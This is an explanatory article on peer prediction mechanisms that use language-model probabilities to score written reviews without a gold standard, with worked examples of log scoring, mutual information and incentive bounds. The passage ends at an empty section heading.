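# Language models as predictors in peer prediction for written reviews

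## How can a review be scored when nobody knows the right answer?

Peer prediction scores people's reports when nobody can look up the correct answer. It scores each report by how well that report predicts what another person reported about the same item. Researchers devised it in the early 2000s for ratings of films, restaurants and online sellers, and for about twenty years it handled only numbers or choices from a short list. Since 2024, computer scientists have used large language models, programs trained to predict text, as the predictor. This extended the method to written reports, including peer reviews of scientific papers, customer reviews and the answers of other language models.

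*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) begins with a short review whose writer got little out of a paper, thinks its methods lack rigour and doubts its conclusions. The review names no method or conclusion and would fit almost any submission. The paper also quotes part of a human-written review from the 2020 machine-learning conference ICLR. This reviewer leans towards rejection because researchers already know how to learn symmetric functions, and cites a textbook exercise that shows this. The reviewer also objects that the submission only shows how to put this knowledge into a neural network at the start and then train it without making things much worse.

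Suppose an editor received both reviews for the same paper and had some reward to hand out, in money or credit. She would like to give more to the second reviewer, but she has no answer key, because whether a result matters is a judgement and a specific review may get its details wrong. She can't rely on length or polish either, since language models now write fluent, on-topic reviews at almost no cost. She could hire people to grade the reviews, but the graders would also need a reason to take care. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, points out that this only moves the problem up one level. She does, however, have the other reviews of the same paper.

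### Paying for a forecast instead of a match

The obvious way to use a second review, paying the first reviewer for agreeing with it, can reward dishonesty. Miller and colleagues show this with a small example in which half of all products are high quality. A buyer has a good experience with a high-quality product 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. A buyer who has a bad experience should lower her opinion of the product, but she should still expect the next buyer to have a good experience with probability 0.54. If the site pays her for matching the next buyer's review, she earns more on average by falsely reporting "good". The incentive to lie is stronger when the product has a better reputation.

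Their remedy is to pay the reviewer for a forecast of a second reviewer's report. The reviewer submits only her own report (the candidate report). From it, the editor uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible report from the second reviewer (the peer report). The editor then compares this forecast with what the second reviewer actually wrote and pays the first according to how accurate it was. The reviewer only has to trust the editor to do the calculation properly.

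The editor can score the forecast with the log scoring rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The scheme works because the expected score is highest for the true probabilities. Someone who believes that an event has probability 0.68 expects a score of −0.63 from stating 0.68 (in natural logarithms), −0.69 from stating 0.5 and −0.81 from stating 0.9. A reviewer therefore gets the highest expected score by telling the editor what she saw, because that gives the editor the right forecast. In the example of the disappointed buyer, an honest "bad" scores −0.69 on average and a false "good" scores −0.75, even though "good" is more likely to match.

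The rest of the argument uses a simpler, symmetric example. A paper is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of two reviewers who read it judges it correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the other. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. So when the first reviewer says "good", the editor forecasts that the second will say "good" with probability 0.68 and "bad" with probability 0.32. The payment is ln 0.68 = −0.39 if the second reviewer says "good" and ln 0.32 = −1.14 if not.

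| What the first reviewer does | Chance that the peer report matches hers | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper and reports honestly | 0.68 | −0.63 |
| Says "good" every time | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| Reads the paper and reports the opposite | 0.32 | −0.90 |

If a reviewer sends in nothing, the editor has to forecast 0.5 for each outcome, which scores −0.69. Honest reading scores higher than this, while saying "good" every time scores lower because the editor bases a fairly confident forecast on a report written without reading the paper. Adding 1.14 to every payment raises the lowest to zero without changing their ranking, and multiplying all payments by a constant can make the difference between reading and not reading as large as the editor can afford. All three scores assume that the second reviewer is honest. In that case, the first reviewer does best by being honest too, so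 honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.

### What the payment measures

The gap between honest reporting (−0.627) and no report at all (−0.693) is 0.066. This number has a name in information theory. It is the mutual information between the two reports: how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Writing X for the candidate report and Y for the peer report, the definition is

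I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) · ln [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) P(y) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of possible reports. It is zero when the reports are independent. Two reviewers who always saw the truth would reach 0.69, so the 0.066 of the example is a small fraction of what is possible, although each reviewer is right four times out of five. Both of them are noisy, and the noise compounds.

An editor who has a single pair of reports in front of her needs the same quantity for that pair. This is the pointwise mutual information, which Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, write as

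log P(peer report given candidate report) − log P(peer report).

In the example, a matching pair scores ln(0.68/0.5) = 0.31 and a clashing pair scores ln(0.32/0.5) = −0.45. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.68 and 0.32, these average to the 0.066 above. An honest reviewer gets the negative score about a third of the time, so any one score is a very noisy guide to the reviewer.

The vague review from the start of this section would fit nearly any paper, so reading it barely changes what the editor expects from the next reviewer, and its pointwise mutual information should be near zero. The specific review makes it more likely that the next reviewer will mention symmetric functions or complain that the result is slight. If the next reviewer does, the specific review earns a positive score. The drawback is that even a true observation earns nothing if no peer report has any bearing on it.

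A reviewer has no reason to dress up her report to raise the score, because altering a report without new access to the item cannot increase its mutual information with the peer report (a theorem called the data-processing inequality). Suppose the honest reviewer in the example reverses her verdict at random one time in four. Agreement with the peer drops from 0.68 to 0.59, and the mutual information drops from 0.066 to 0.016. No other way of scrambling, shortening or embellishing her verdict would raise the mutual information above 0.066; to do that, she would have to read the paper more closely.

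The theorem allows misreporting to leave the mutual information unchanged. A reviewer who always reports the opposite of what she saw still has a mutual information of 0.066 with her peer, since anyone who knew her habit could reverse her reports. She earned −0.90 in the table only because the editor assumed her reports were truthful when making the forecast. The inequality also applies to true probabilities and to averages over many papers. An editor who uses estimated probabilities is protected only to the extent that the estimates are right.

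### Where the probabilities come from

So far we have assumed that the editor knows the joint distribution of the reports, which is the probability of each combination of reports. In the example, the probability is 0.34 that both reviewers say "good", 0.34 that both say "bad", and 0.16 for each of the two ways they can disagree. Without these numbers, the editor cannot turn one reviewer's "good" into a forecast of 0.68 that the other will also say "good", and the mechanism cannot work.

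Miller and colleagues suggest using past ratings to estimate how one rating changes the probability of another. A website could sort its products into nine types, from those that 10% of users rated well to those that 90% rated well, and count the products in each. In their illustration, one favourable rating raises the probability of another from 0.50 to 0.59. This works because the same few ratings recur often. A scoring rule could in principle also elicit richer reports, such as a full account of an evening in a restaurant, but that account might run to pages. They judged eliciting such detail often impractical and turned to coarse scales such as one to five stars.

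Later researchers looked for ways to do without a known joint distribution, and most of their work follows one of two routes.

One approach gives the same two people many similar tasks and uses their reports to work out how the two people's answers are related. Yuqing Kong, a computer scientist at Peking University, devised a version that needs only a fixed number of tasks, which is four when reports have two possible values. For that case, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, worked out the version of the payment that varies least. Both reviewers receive 8/3 if they agreed on all four papers or disagreed on all four, provided each called two good and two bad. Both lose 4/3 if each of the four combinations of good and bad occurred once, and otherwise they receive nothing. On average, this pays 1 to two reviewers who always see the truth, 0.13 to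 the two reviewers in our example, and nothing to anyone who reports without looking.

Aznag and colleagues prove that the editor needs at least four report pairs. With three or fewer, the only payment that is zero on average for independent reports, respects the data-processing inequality and equals its target exactly on average, whatever the joint distribution, is a payment of zero. The reason is fairly simple for two-valued reports. The probability of a particular batch of k report pairs is a product of k entries from the table, so the expected payment is a weighted sum of such products. Call the entries a and b in the first row, and c and d in the second. The expression ad − bc is zero exactly when the reports are independent, but it is negative when the reviewers tend to disagree. The expected payment must never be negative, because otherwise a reviewer could raise it to zero by ignoring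 what she saw and reporting at random. The formula therefore has to include the square, (ad − bc)², which needs four pairs because each of its terms is a product of four entries.

### Why text defeats both routes

Four papers per pair of reviewers is manageable, but the number grows with the number of possible reports. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, shows that when each reviewer chooses among n possible reports, 2n tasks are both necessary and sufficient. A five-star scale therefore requires ten papers. A written review that only answered twenty yes-or-no questions about a paper could take about a million forms, so both reviewers would have to review the same two million or so papers. Actual prose has vastly more possible forms.

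Another of Kong's results is a bigger problem for text than the count. If one of the n admissible reports never occurs, any payment of this kind is zero on average, however closely the reports that do occur are related. This matters little for star ratings, but almost none of the reviews that someone could write ever occur.

Even an estimate of mutual information that is somewhat off for any given number of papers, and becomes accurate only as that number grows, needs too many samples to be practical. According to *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014), a paper on statistical estimation, the number required grows like n² divided by the logarithm of n, which is on the order of 80 billion for the twenty-point review.

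Aznag and colleagues get below the limit of four tasks by letting the number of tasks vary. In one of their schemes, the editor keeps handing out papers until the first reviewer repeats her first report, then checks whether the second reviewer has also repeated his. A faster scheme needs only three tasks on average, but it starts by looking for two identical report pairs. Ratings repeat quickly, but reviewers who write freely will almost never produce the same text twice, so the first scheme would never finish and the second would stop after two papers and pay nobody.

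The other approach is to ask people directly for the missing probabilities. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004), each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and high scores go to answers that turn out "more common than collectively predicted". Our two-valued example shows how this can reward honesty without any prior table. Suppose the paper is in fact good and many reviewers read it. 80% see that it is good and expect 68% of the others to say so, while the remaining 20% think it is bad and expect only 32% to call it good. Their average prediction is 61%, but the actual share is 80%, so "good" is more common than predicted and scores high. A reviewer does not know which answer will be more common than predicted, but what she saw is her best clue, even if she thinks she is in the minority.

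The question doesn't work for written reviews, because nobody can state a probability for each review that a colleague might write. Counting how often each review occurs doesn't help either, because every review is unique and so all are equally rare. Lu and colleagues note that both methods learn the relation between reports from the reports or predictions that people submit, so both work best when the possible reports are few or numerical.

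An editor could use the older mechanisms if she reduced each review to a score from one to ten, but she would lose most of what she wanted to pay for. The specific reviewer's objection about symmetric functions and the vague reviewer's noncommittal remark might both get a four. Lu and colleagues note that editors often rely more on a review's arguments than on its score, and that ratings on online platforms have become so inflated that they distinguish little.

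### A predictor that has read other texts

The impossibility results assume an editor who knows nothing about how reports relate beyond the few she has collected, and who wants a payment that is right for every possible joint distribution. If she already knew the distribution, she would need only a single pair of reports. She could score the pair by its pointwise mutual information, and over many papers these scores would average to exactly the mutual information.

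A language model is trained on an enormous quantity of text and can assign a probability to any passage as the continuation of any other. It can therefore estimate how likely a peer report is given the candidate report, even if neither text has appeared before. Lu and colleagues proposed using a language model to supply this probability, which the original mechanism lacked, and built their Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) on that idea. They note that, oddly, the task may become easier when the reports are far more complex. A paragraph about symmetric functions gives a language model much more to work with than a score of "four out of ten" alone.

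In exchange, the editor gives up the guarantee for every possible distribution. Xu and colleagues prove that a more informative set of reviews scores at least as high as a noisier one, but only up to a margin of error and only under the strong assumption that the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. No one can check that assumption directly, for the same reason that no one could tabulate the reviews.

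## How does a language model measure what one review says about another?

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. It doesn't store a list of possible reviews and their probabilities. In a chatbot, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Lu and colleagues use the same probabilities to score a review, but they don't have the software pick any tokens.

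They put the candidate report in the prompt, tell the model that it is the paper's second reviewer, and instruct it to give its own judgements. They then feed in the peer report as though it were the model's answer, and record the probability the model gave each token just before that token appeared. The model doesn't have to generate the peer report itself, which it would almost never do.

The chain rule of probability combines these numbers into a probability for the whole peer report:

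P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Here x is the candidate report and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the peer report y. If 300 tokens each have a probability of 0.3, the product is tiny, about 10⁻¹⁵⁷. The editor therefore adds the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which gives log P(y | x), or −361 in this case.

Suppose the candidate report objects that researchers already know how to learn symmetric functions, and the whole peer report is "The problem is too easy". The probabilities in this table are invented.

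| Token of the peer report | Probability with the candidate report in the prompt | Probability without it | Gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| problem | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| is | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| too | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| easy | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Whole report | 0.00024 | 0.000015 | 2.8 |

The five logarithms add up to −8.3 with the candidate report in the prompt and −11.1 without it. The candidate report therefore makes the peer report 16 times as likely. Half of the gain in log probability comes from the last word. "The" and "is" gain nothing because they are about equally likely in any review.

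Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. "Easy" gets 0.40 partly because it follows "The problem is too". If the peer then wrote that simpler methods would do, that wouldn't be very surprising after "too easy", so predicting it would add little to the candidate report's score. As long as the model's probabilities are good, using the chain rule avoids counting the same idea twice.

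### Four scores from one calculation

GPPM applies the log scoring rule to the model's forecast, so it pays the reviewer log P(peer report given candidate report), which is −8.3 in the example. The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM) uses the same formula but adds a synopsis to the prompt. The synopsis is material that everyone can see with little effort, such as the paper's abstract.

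Xu and colleagues wanted to grade reviews and the language models that write them, rather than pay reviewers. So they take the log probability of the peer report given the candidate report and subtract its log probability without the candidate report. They compute the second value by running the same prompt with "Not Available" in place of the candidate report. They call the difference the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM), and the version with a synopsis GEM-S.

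| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| GPPM | log P(peer given candidate) |
| GSPPM | log P(peer given candidate and synopsis) |
| GEM | log P(peer given candidate) − log P(peer) |
| GEM-S | log P(peer given candidate and synopsis) − log P(peer given synopsis) |

GEM for a single pair of reports is the model's estimate of their pointwise mutual information, which is 2.8 in the example. The average GEM over many papers estimates the mutual information.

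The subtraction doesn't change a reviewer's incentives, because the subtracted term depends only on the peer report and, in GEM-S, on the synopsis. She controls neither as long as she can't influence what her peer writes. In the example, subtracting −11.1 raises the score of every review she might submit by 11.1, so the same review still has the highest expected score, by the same margin.

But the subtraction matters a lot when comparing reviewers. Suppose Ann's peer wrote a long review with a log probability of −360, which Ann's report raises to −340. Ben's peer wrote a few lines with a log probability of −60, which Ben's report raises to −58. GPPM gives Ann −340 and Ben −58, so Ben scores far higher only because his peer wrote less. GEM subtracts the original log probability, giving Ann 20 and Ben 2.

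A reviewer's score still depends partly on the luck of which peer they are compared with. No probability can exceed one, so Ben could never have scored more than 60 from his peer's few lines, while Ann could have scored up to 360. Averaging over several peers reduces the effect of luck. When Xu and colleagues scored students' reviews of project proposals, they compared each review with every other review of the same proposal and took the mean.

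The subtracted term also only roughly approximates P(peer report), which is the probability of the peer report averaged over everything the first reviewer might have written. The term instead uses a prompt that contains "Not Available". Any real review, however empty, may help the model predict the peer report by showing what a list of judgements looks like, so a vague review won't necessarily score zero. This error doesn't affect incentives, because it is the same for every report the reviewer might submit.

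The estimates can be far from the true values. Xu and colleagues scored reviews by twenty language models twice, once with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and once with the 70-billion-parameter version. The two predictors ranked the twenty models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the reviews by Claude 3 Opus, which came first in both rankings, averaged 60.9 with the small predictor and 25.8 with the large one. The true mutual information is a single number, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing reviews than for stating how much information a review contains.

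True mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that Ann's review and her peer's give the same amount of information about each other. A language model's estimates may not be symmetric. To check, Xu and colleagues calculated the joint probability of 5,328 pairs of ICLR reviews, starting with each review in turn, and found a rank correlation of 0.943 between the two orders. This is weaker evidence of symmetry than it looks, because the joint probability depends heavily on the combined length of the two reviews, which is the same in either order. Pointwise mutual information is a small difference between large numbers, so estimates of it could still differ between the two orders.

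### What else the predictor picks up

In the invented example, the gain came from the reviewer's objection, but in real reviews much of it can come from other features of the prompt, because anything in the prompt may change the probability of the next token. Lu and colleagues call these easy sources of prediction "shortcuts", a term from machine learning, where an image classifier may recognise cows only when there is grass behind them.

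A candidate report can help the model predict a peer report without assessing the paper's quality. If the candidate report is polished prose under tidy headings, the model will tend to give a higher probability to a peer report in the same style. The paper's topic can also help. Lu and colleagues point out that once a candidate report makes clear that the paper proposes a new learning algorithm, words such as "loss function" and "training" become more likely in the peer report. Most reviewers also summarise the paper before they judge it, so a candidate report that merely repeats the abstract can predict the opening of the peer report quite well.

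The data-processing inequality does not prevent a reviewer from raising their score by copying the abstract. The abstract contains real information about the paper that helps predict what the peer wrote, but copying it takes almost no effort. By contrast, any score that a reviewer gains or loses through style probably reflects an error in the model's probabilities, because two strangers who review the same paper have little reason to write alike.

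Lu and colleagues use two remedies. Without a remedy, their scores did not separate GPT-4's reviews from human ones, but either remedy was enough to separate them.

### Rewriting every report in one style

The first remedy is to have a language model rewrite both the candidate report and the peer report as lists before scoring. Each line contains one evaluation and begins with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". Lu and colleagues instruct the model to keep the lines short and to leave out details such as topics, methods, findings and mathematical symbols. This preprocessing removes the summary of the paper and most differences in style. GEM and GEM-S include this step, and Xu and colleagues call the version without it GEM-raw.

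Lu and colleagues print the result for one review of the ICLR paper on symmetric functions. GPT-4 turned the review into seven lines, including a criticism of the paper "for addressing a learning problem that is already well-understood". This keeps the gist of the reviewer's objection that researchers already know how to learn symmetric functions, but omits the name of the functions and the textbook exercise cited as proof. GPT-4 did not follow the instruction completely, since other lines still mention a particular lemma and figure.

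This remedy loses detail. The vague reviewer who thinks the methods lack rigour would get a line like "The reviewer criticizes the rigour of the methods". A careful reviewer who found a specific mistake in a proof might end up with nearly the same line. Her extra work then earns her little, even if her peer found the same mistake. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between keeping details and distilling what is essential, and they recommend adapting the instructions to each task. They also say they didn't refine their prompts much.

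### Giving the predictor the abstract

The second remedy is to put the synopsis in the prompt. Suppose the peer report opens with a summary of the paper, and this summary has a log probability of −40 when the prompt contains no information about the paper and −25 when it contains the abstract. A reviewer who submits a copy of the abstract then earns 15 points from this passage under GEM. Under GEM-S, the abstract is already in the prompt, so her copy leaves the log probability at about −25 and she earns about zero. Under GSPPM, she gets −25, the same as if she had submitted an empty page.

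The remainder is the conditional mutual information, which is how much the candidate report reveals about the peer report beyond what the synopsis reveals. The choice of synopsis therefore determines which knowledge goes unrewarded. Xu and colleagues tried two synopses for scientific papers. One was the abstract alone, and the other added a list of strengths and weaknesses that GPT-4o extracted from the paper's full text, where its authors had mentioned them. With the longer synopsis, a reviewer gets no credit for repeating limitations that the authors have already admitted, so the score depends more on her own criticism.

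Other kinds of review may lack a good synopsis. Lu and colleagues did not test GSPPM on Yelp restaurant reviews because they had no suitable description of each restaurant. Xu and colleagues used each restaurant's Yelp categories, which reveal far less about a restaurant than an abstract does about a paper.

A synopsis can also reduce an honest reviewer's reward. For example, the abstract of the paper on symmetric functions mentions that it considers networks with one hidden layer, and anyone who knows the field could guess that reviewers will complain about this restriction. A reviewer who reads the whole paper and concludes that the restriction is a serious weakness will earn little for saying so, because the model could predict the complaint from the abstract. A lazy reviewer, meanwhile, may know slightly more than the synopsis contains. Lu and colleagues give the example of someone who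 reads the introduction and glances at the rest. If her peer mentions something from the introduction that the abstract leaves out, she can still earn points for it.

### Scoring judgements instead of tokens

Lu and colleagues implemented their mechanism in three ways. Token-Raw applies the token calculation to the reports as the reviewers wrote them, and Token-Preprocess applies it to the rewritten lists. Both require access to the model's probabilities. Judgment is for closed models that return only text.

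Judgment starts from the same lists. The editor shows a language model the candidate's list and then the peer's, and asks it to rate each line of the peer's list from −3 to +3, giving its reasons first. A rating of −3 means the candidate report directly contradicts the line, 0 means it has no bearing on the line, and +3 means it directly supports the line. The prompt also defines +1 as meaning that the candidate report makes the line about twice as likely, +2 four times as likely, and +3 more than eight times as likely. Ratings of −1, −2 and −3 mean the line becomes half as likely, a quarter as likely, and less than an eighth as likely.

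Each point therefore represents roughly one doubling in likelihood, so the ratings are base-2 logarithms. The editor adds them up to get the score. Because the ratings measure changes in likelihood, their sum estimates pointwise mutual information, as GEM does, rather than the log probability that defines GPPM. Lu and colleagues justify this with the incentive argument above, that the two quantities differ only by a term that doesn't depend on what the reviewer reports.

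In one of their examples, the first customer of a restaurant praises the service, the crispy wings and the casual atmosphere. The second customer makes three points:

- The restaurant is clean. The first customer did not mention this, so the rating is 0.
- The staff are excellent and the service is prompt. This matches the first review, so the rating is +3.
- The mango habanero wings taste bad. The first customer liked the wings but did not mention this flavour, so the rating is −1.

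The first customer's score is 2, which means that her review makes the second about four times as likely.

Adding the ratings is correct only if the judgements are independent, so that one complaint by the peer doesn't make another more likely. Complaints in real reviews are not independent. In the worked example for the paper on symmetric functions, the candidate report questions one figure and suggests moving figures from the appendix to the main paper. The peer report criticises plots that are hard to read, recommends line plots and wants important plots in the main paper. GPT-4 rated these three lines +3, +2 and +2. Their sum implies that the candidate report made the three complaints 2⁷ = 128 times as likely. But a reviewer who dislikes the plots will often complain about them more than once, so the second and third complaints are much less surprising after the first. Token scoring allows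 for this because each probability depends on the text before it, whereas Judgment counts much the same evidence three times.

Judgment also leaves out everything that the peer did not write. If J is the set of all possible judgements, and they are independent, the probability of the peer report is

P(y | x) = ∏ P(w in y | x) · ∏ P(w not in y | x),

where the first product runs over the judgements that the peer made and the second over all the others in J. Nobody can list all possible judgements about a paper, so Lu and colleagues drop the second product.

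This changes what a reviewer loses when her peer raises different points. In token scoring, the probabilities of all possible peer reports add up to one. If her report raises the probability that her peer complains about the plots, it must lower the probability of other peer reports, so she loses points if her peer writes about something else. In Judgment, she loses nothing for a comment that her peer neither repeats nor contradicts, so she could list thirty criticisms in the hope that a few match. The prompt favours her further, because it discourages ratings of 0 unless the model can find no potential support or contradiction.

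Lu and colleagues also tried a version that counts missing judgements. They sorted judgements from past reviews into 30 groups. For each group, they counted how often two reviewers of the same item both made or both omitted a judgement of that kind. This version needs historical data, treats the groups as independent and reduces each review to 30 yes-or-no entries. It performed worse than the other methods, probably because it discards so much of the text.

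They describe Judgment as a workable heuristic rather than an accurate estimate of the probability. But there are reasons to work with statements even when token probabilities are available. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested TVD-MI, which has a language model compare whole texts, against scores that divide reports into tokens or statements. The score that best resisted manipulation overall works with statements.

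### Which models can serve as the predictor

For token scoring, the editor needs the probabilities a model assigns to a text it did not write. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public, can read these directly. Lu and colleagues used Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters for this reason, and Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.1. Both groups used closed models for tasks that require only the model's text output. Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite the ICLR reviews and rate the judgements, and GPT-3.5 to rewrite the shorter Yelp reviews. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o for rewriting.

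With a closed model, the editor depends on what the company's interface returns. Lu and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial interfaces usually gave no token probabilities. An interface that gives probabilities only for tokens the model generated is not enough either, because the model did not write the peer report.

An editor without access to these probabilities can ask the model to state them. *PromptNCE* (2026) compares five ways of estimating pointwise mutual information from prompts alone, using three public datasets where human data provide the correct values. The simplest is to ask for the number directly. Another is to ask separately for the probability of one text with and without the other. A third, contrastive approach has the model judge the true text against a list of alternatives, including an "OTHER" category for the probability of all texts not on the list.

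## When is a careful and honest review the best strategy?

All of these methods give the editor estimated probabilities. The argument for honesty in the two-valued example assumed exact probabilities and left out the effort of reading the paper. Lu and colleagues work out how much of that argument still holds when careful reading takes effort and the predictor makes errors.

### Three levels of effort

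In the model, two reviewers receive the same paper and each decides how much effort to put in. A reviewer who makes no effort has no cost and learns nothing. If she skims the paper, at a small cost c_low, she might learn whether it is well written. If she reads it carefully, at a larger cost c_high, she also learns whether the idea is new, the method sound and the experiments valid. She then submits any report she likes, honest or not. The editor pays her α times her score plus a fixed amount. She chooses the effort and report that maximize her average payment minus the cost of her effort.

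Let X be what a reviewer would conclude from reading a paper carefully, L what she would conclude from skimming it, and Y her peer's report. Suppose that L is a function of X, so a careful reader knows everything a skimmer knows. Suppose also that the two reviewers' conclusions are independent given the paper, so any resemblance between them comes only from the paper. Both assumptions fail if a lazy reviewer skips the paper and reads an online discussion that her peer has also read. She may then predict the peer's report better than a reviewer who spent a day on the proofs.

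Lu and colleagues also assume that any two different conclusions lead to different forecasts of the peer report. This can't be literally true of text, because a reviewer can word the same opinion in many ways. The exception is harmless, since a reviewer gains nothing by switching to a wording that produces the same forecast.

### What an accurate predictor guarantees

The guarantee depends on how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. Lu and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected log score that a forecaster loses by stating the probabilities Q when the true ones are P:

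D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ].

For example, someone who forecasts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.68 loses 0.18 on average.

The result assumes that the predictor's error, D( P(Y | x) ‖ P_model(Y | x) ), is at most ε for every conclusion x that careful reading might lead to. The reviewers must also know that this bound holds. If the peer has read the paper carefully and reports honestly, a careful and honest review then has at least the following advantage in expected score.

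| What the reviewer might do instead | Smallest possible advantage of careful, honest reviewing |
|---|---|
| Read carefully but alter the report | −ε |
| Skim, then report anything | I(X; Y given L) − ε |
| Not read, then report anything | I(X; Y) − ε |

Here I(X; Y given L) is how much more careful reading tells a reviewer about the peer report than skimming does. With a perfect predictor, ε is zero and no other strategy scores higher than a careful and honest review.

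The first half of the proof gives a lower bound on an honest, careful reviewer's expected score. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the peer report that remains once X is known, and a perfect forecast based on X scores −H(Y | X) on average. In the two-valued example, this score is −0.63. The actual forecast loses at most ε relative to the perfect one, so the reviewer can expect at least −H(Y | X) − ε.

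The second half gives an upper limit on the score that any other reviewer can expect. The predictor turns whatever she submits into a forecast, and no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities given what she knows. So she can expect at most −H(Y | X) if she read carefully, −H(Y | L) if she skimmed and −H(Y) if she did neither. These limits hold however badly the predictor handles her altered report. Subtracting them from the honest reviewer's minimum gives the table, because H(Y | L) − H(Y | X) equals I(X; Y given L).

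A careful reader can therefore gain from altering her report only by correcting the predictor's errors. Suppose she thinks the paper is good, so the true probability of a "good" peer report is 0.68, but the predictor's forecast after a plain "good" is too high, at 0.9. If she honestly writes "good", her average score is −0.81. If writing "probably good" would produce a forecast of 0.68, she can raise her average score to −0.63 by hedging. This gain of 0.18 is the full loss from the predictor's error, so no other wording could gain her more.

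The proof covers token scoring but not Judgment, because the upper limit applies only if the probabilities of all possible peer reports sum to at most one, and Judgment's ratings may not meet that condition.

### Related bounds for GEM and other scores

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu et al.) uses the same proof for its result about more and less informative reviews, and ε is the result's margin of error. The paper prints the divergence as D(P_model ‖ P), but its proof needs the reverse order, D(P ‖ P_model).

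The order matters when the predictor gives a rare event far too little probability. Suppose 1% of peers make a certain complaint and the predictor gives it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In the printed order, the error is only 0.01, because the average is weighted by the predictor's own probabilities and the complaint gets almost no weight. In the order that the proof needs, the error is 2.25. An honest reviewer loses this much on average, because she loses over 200 points each time the complaint appears.

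In *Scoring Rules!*, Xu and colleagues prove a looser bound for a wider family of scores based on mutual information. They assume that the average score is within ε of the true mutual information, both for the original reports and for every manipulated version in some set. A manipulated report then scores at most ε above the information it contains, and the original scores at most ε below the information it contains. By the data-processing inequality, the manipulated report contains no more information than the original, so manipulation can raise the average score by at most 2ε.

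The bounds differ by a factor of two, but the larger difference is in which reports the predictor must predict accurately. Here, ε is small only if the predictor is also accurate on padded, slanted and rewritten reports, which may be unlike its training data. Xu and colleagues call this a strong condition and warn that the error may be large for such texts. The GPPM bound needs accuracy only on honest reports, because the log scoring rule limits the score of every other report. The same is true of GEM, because its subtraction doesn't change incentives.

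### How much the editor has to pay

A higher expected score is no use to a reviewer if it doesn't cover her extra effort. The editor can make up for this by paying more per point. Lu and colleagues set the payment per point at

α = max [ (c_high − c_low) / I(X; Y given L), c_high / I(X; Y) ].

The first fraction makes careful reading worth the extra effort over skimming, and the second makes it worth the full effort compared with not reading at all. With this α, if her peer is careful and honest, a reviewer can gain at most αε on average by changing only her own behaviour, so careful and honest reviewing is an approximate equilibrium.

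Suppose careful reading costs $10 and skimming costs $2. Careful reading yields 5 points of information about the peer report, 2 of which skimming would miss. The first fraction is 8/2 = 4 and the second is 10/5 = 2, so the editor pays the larger, $4 per point. With a perfect predictor, a careful reader earns $20 more than someone who submits an empty page, which leaves her $10 after costs. A skimmer earns $12 more for her 3 points, which also leaves her $10. The formula gives the lowest rate at which skimming is no better than careful reading, and a slightly higher rate would make careful reading strictly best.

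The next table shows how much better off a reviewer is sure to be, at $4 per point, by writing a careful and honest review rather than choosing an alternative. A negative number means the alternative could leave the reviewer better off by up to that amount.

| Alternative | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully but alter the report | $0 | −$2 | −$20 |
| Skim | $0 | −$2 | −$20 |
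| Not read | $10 | $8 | −$10 |

With an error of 0.5, the editor can rule out any gain from skimming by paying more. Careful reading is sure to score at least 1.5 points more than skimming, so $5.33 per point covers the extra $8. But the higher rate also raises what a careful reader might gain by altering her report, from $2 to $2.67.

With an error of 5, paying more doesn't help. Skimming misses only 2 points of information, so the guaranteed advantage of careful reading is 2 − 5 = −3 points, and each extra dollar per point makes the worst case worse. Careful reading may still be worthwhile in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In this example, the error must be below 2 for the guarantee to hold, however large the editor's budget.

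The proof for GSPPM, which adds a synopsis, is the same except that it counts only information the synopsis doesn't contain. Suppose the abstract reveals exactly what skimming would. A careful review then scores 2 points more than an empty page instead of 5, and a skimmed review scores no more than an empty page. The formula now gives $5 per point, because 2 points have to cover the whole $10. The editor still spends less, because she no longer pays for what anyone could learn from the abstract. If she sets the fixed amount so that an empty page earns nothing, a careful review costs her $10 with the synopsis and $20 without it. This assumes, as Lu and colleagues do when they compare the two mechanisms, that the predictor is equally accurate with and without the synopsis.

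The model also accounts for the effort of reading but not the effort of writing. In the GEM paper, Xu and colleagues suggest that human reviewers leave out minor points, and points the authors have already made, because writing them takes time. At $4 per point of score, a remark that raises the expected score by 0.1 adds 40 cents to the reviewer's expected pay. A careful reviewer may reasonably decide that this isn't worth writing a paragraph for, even though under the theorem a full and honest report is her best choice.

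### How large the error might be

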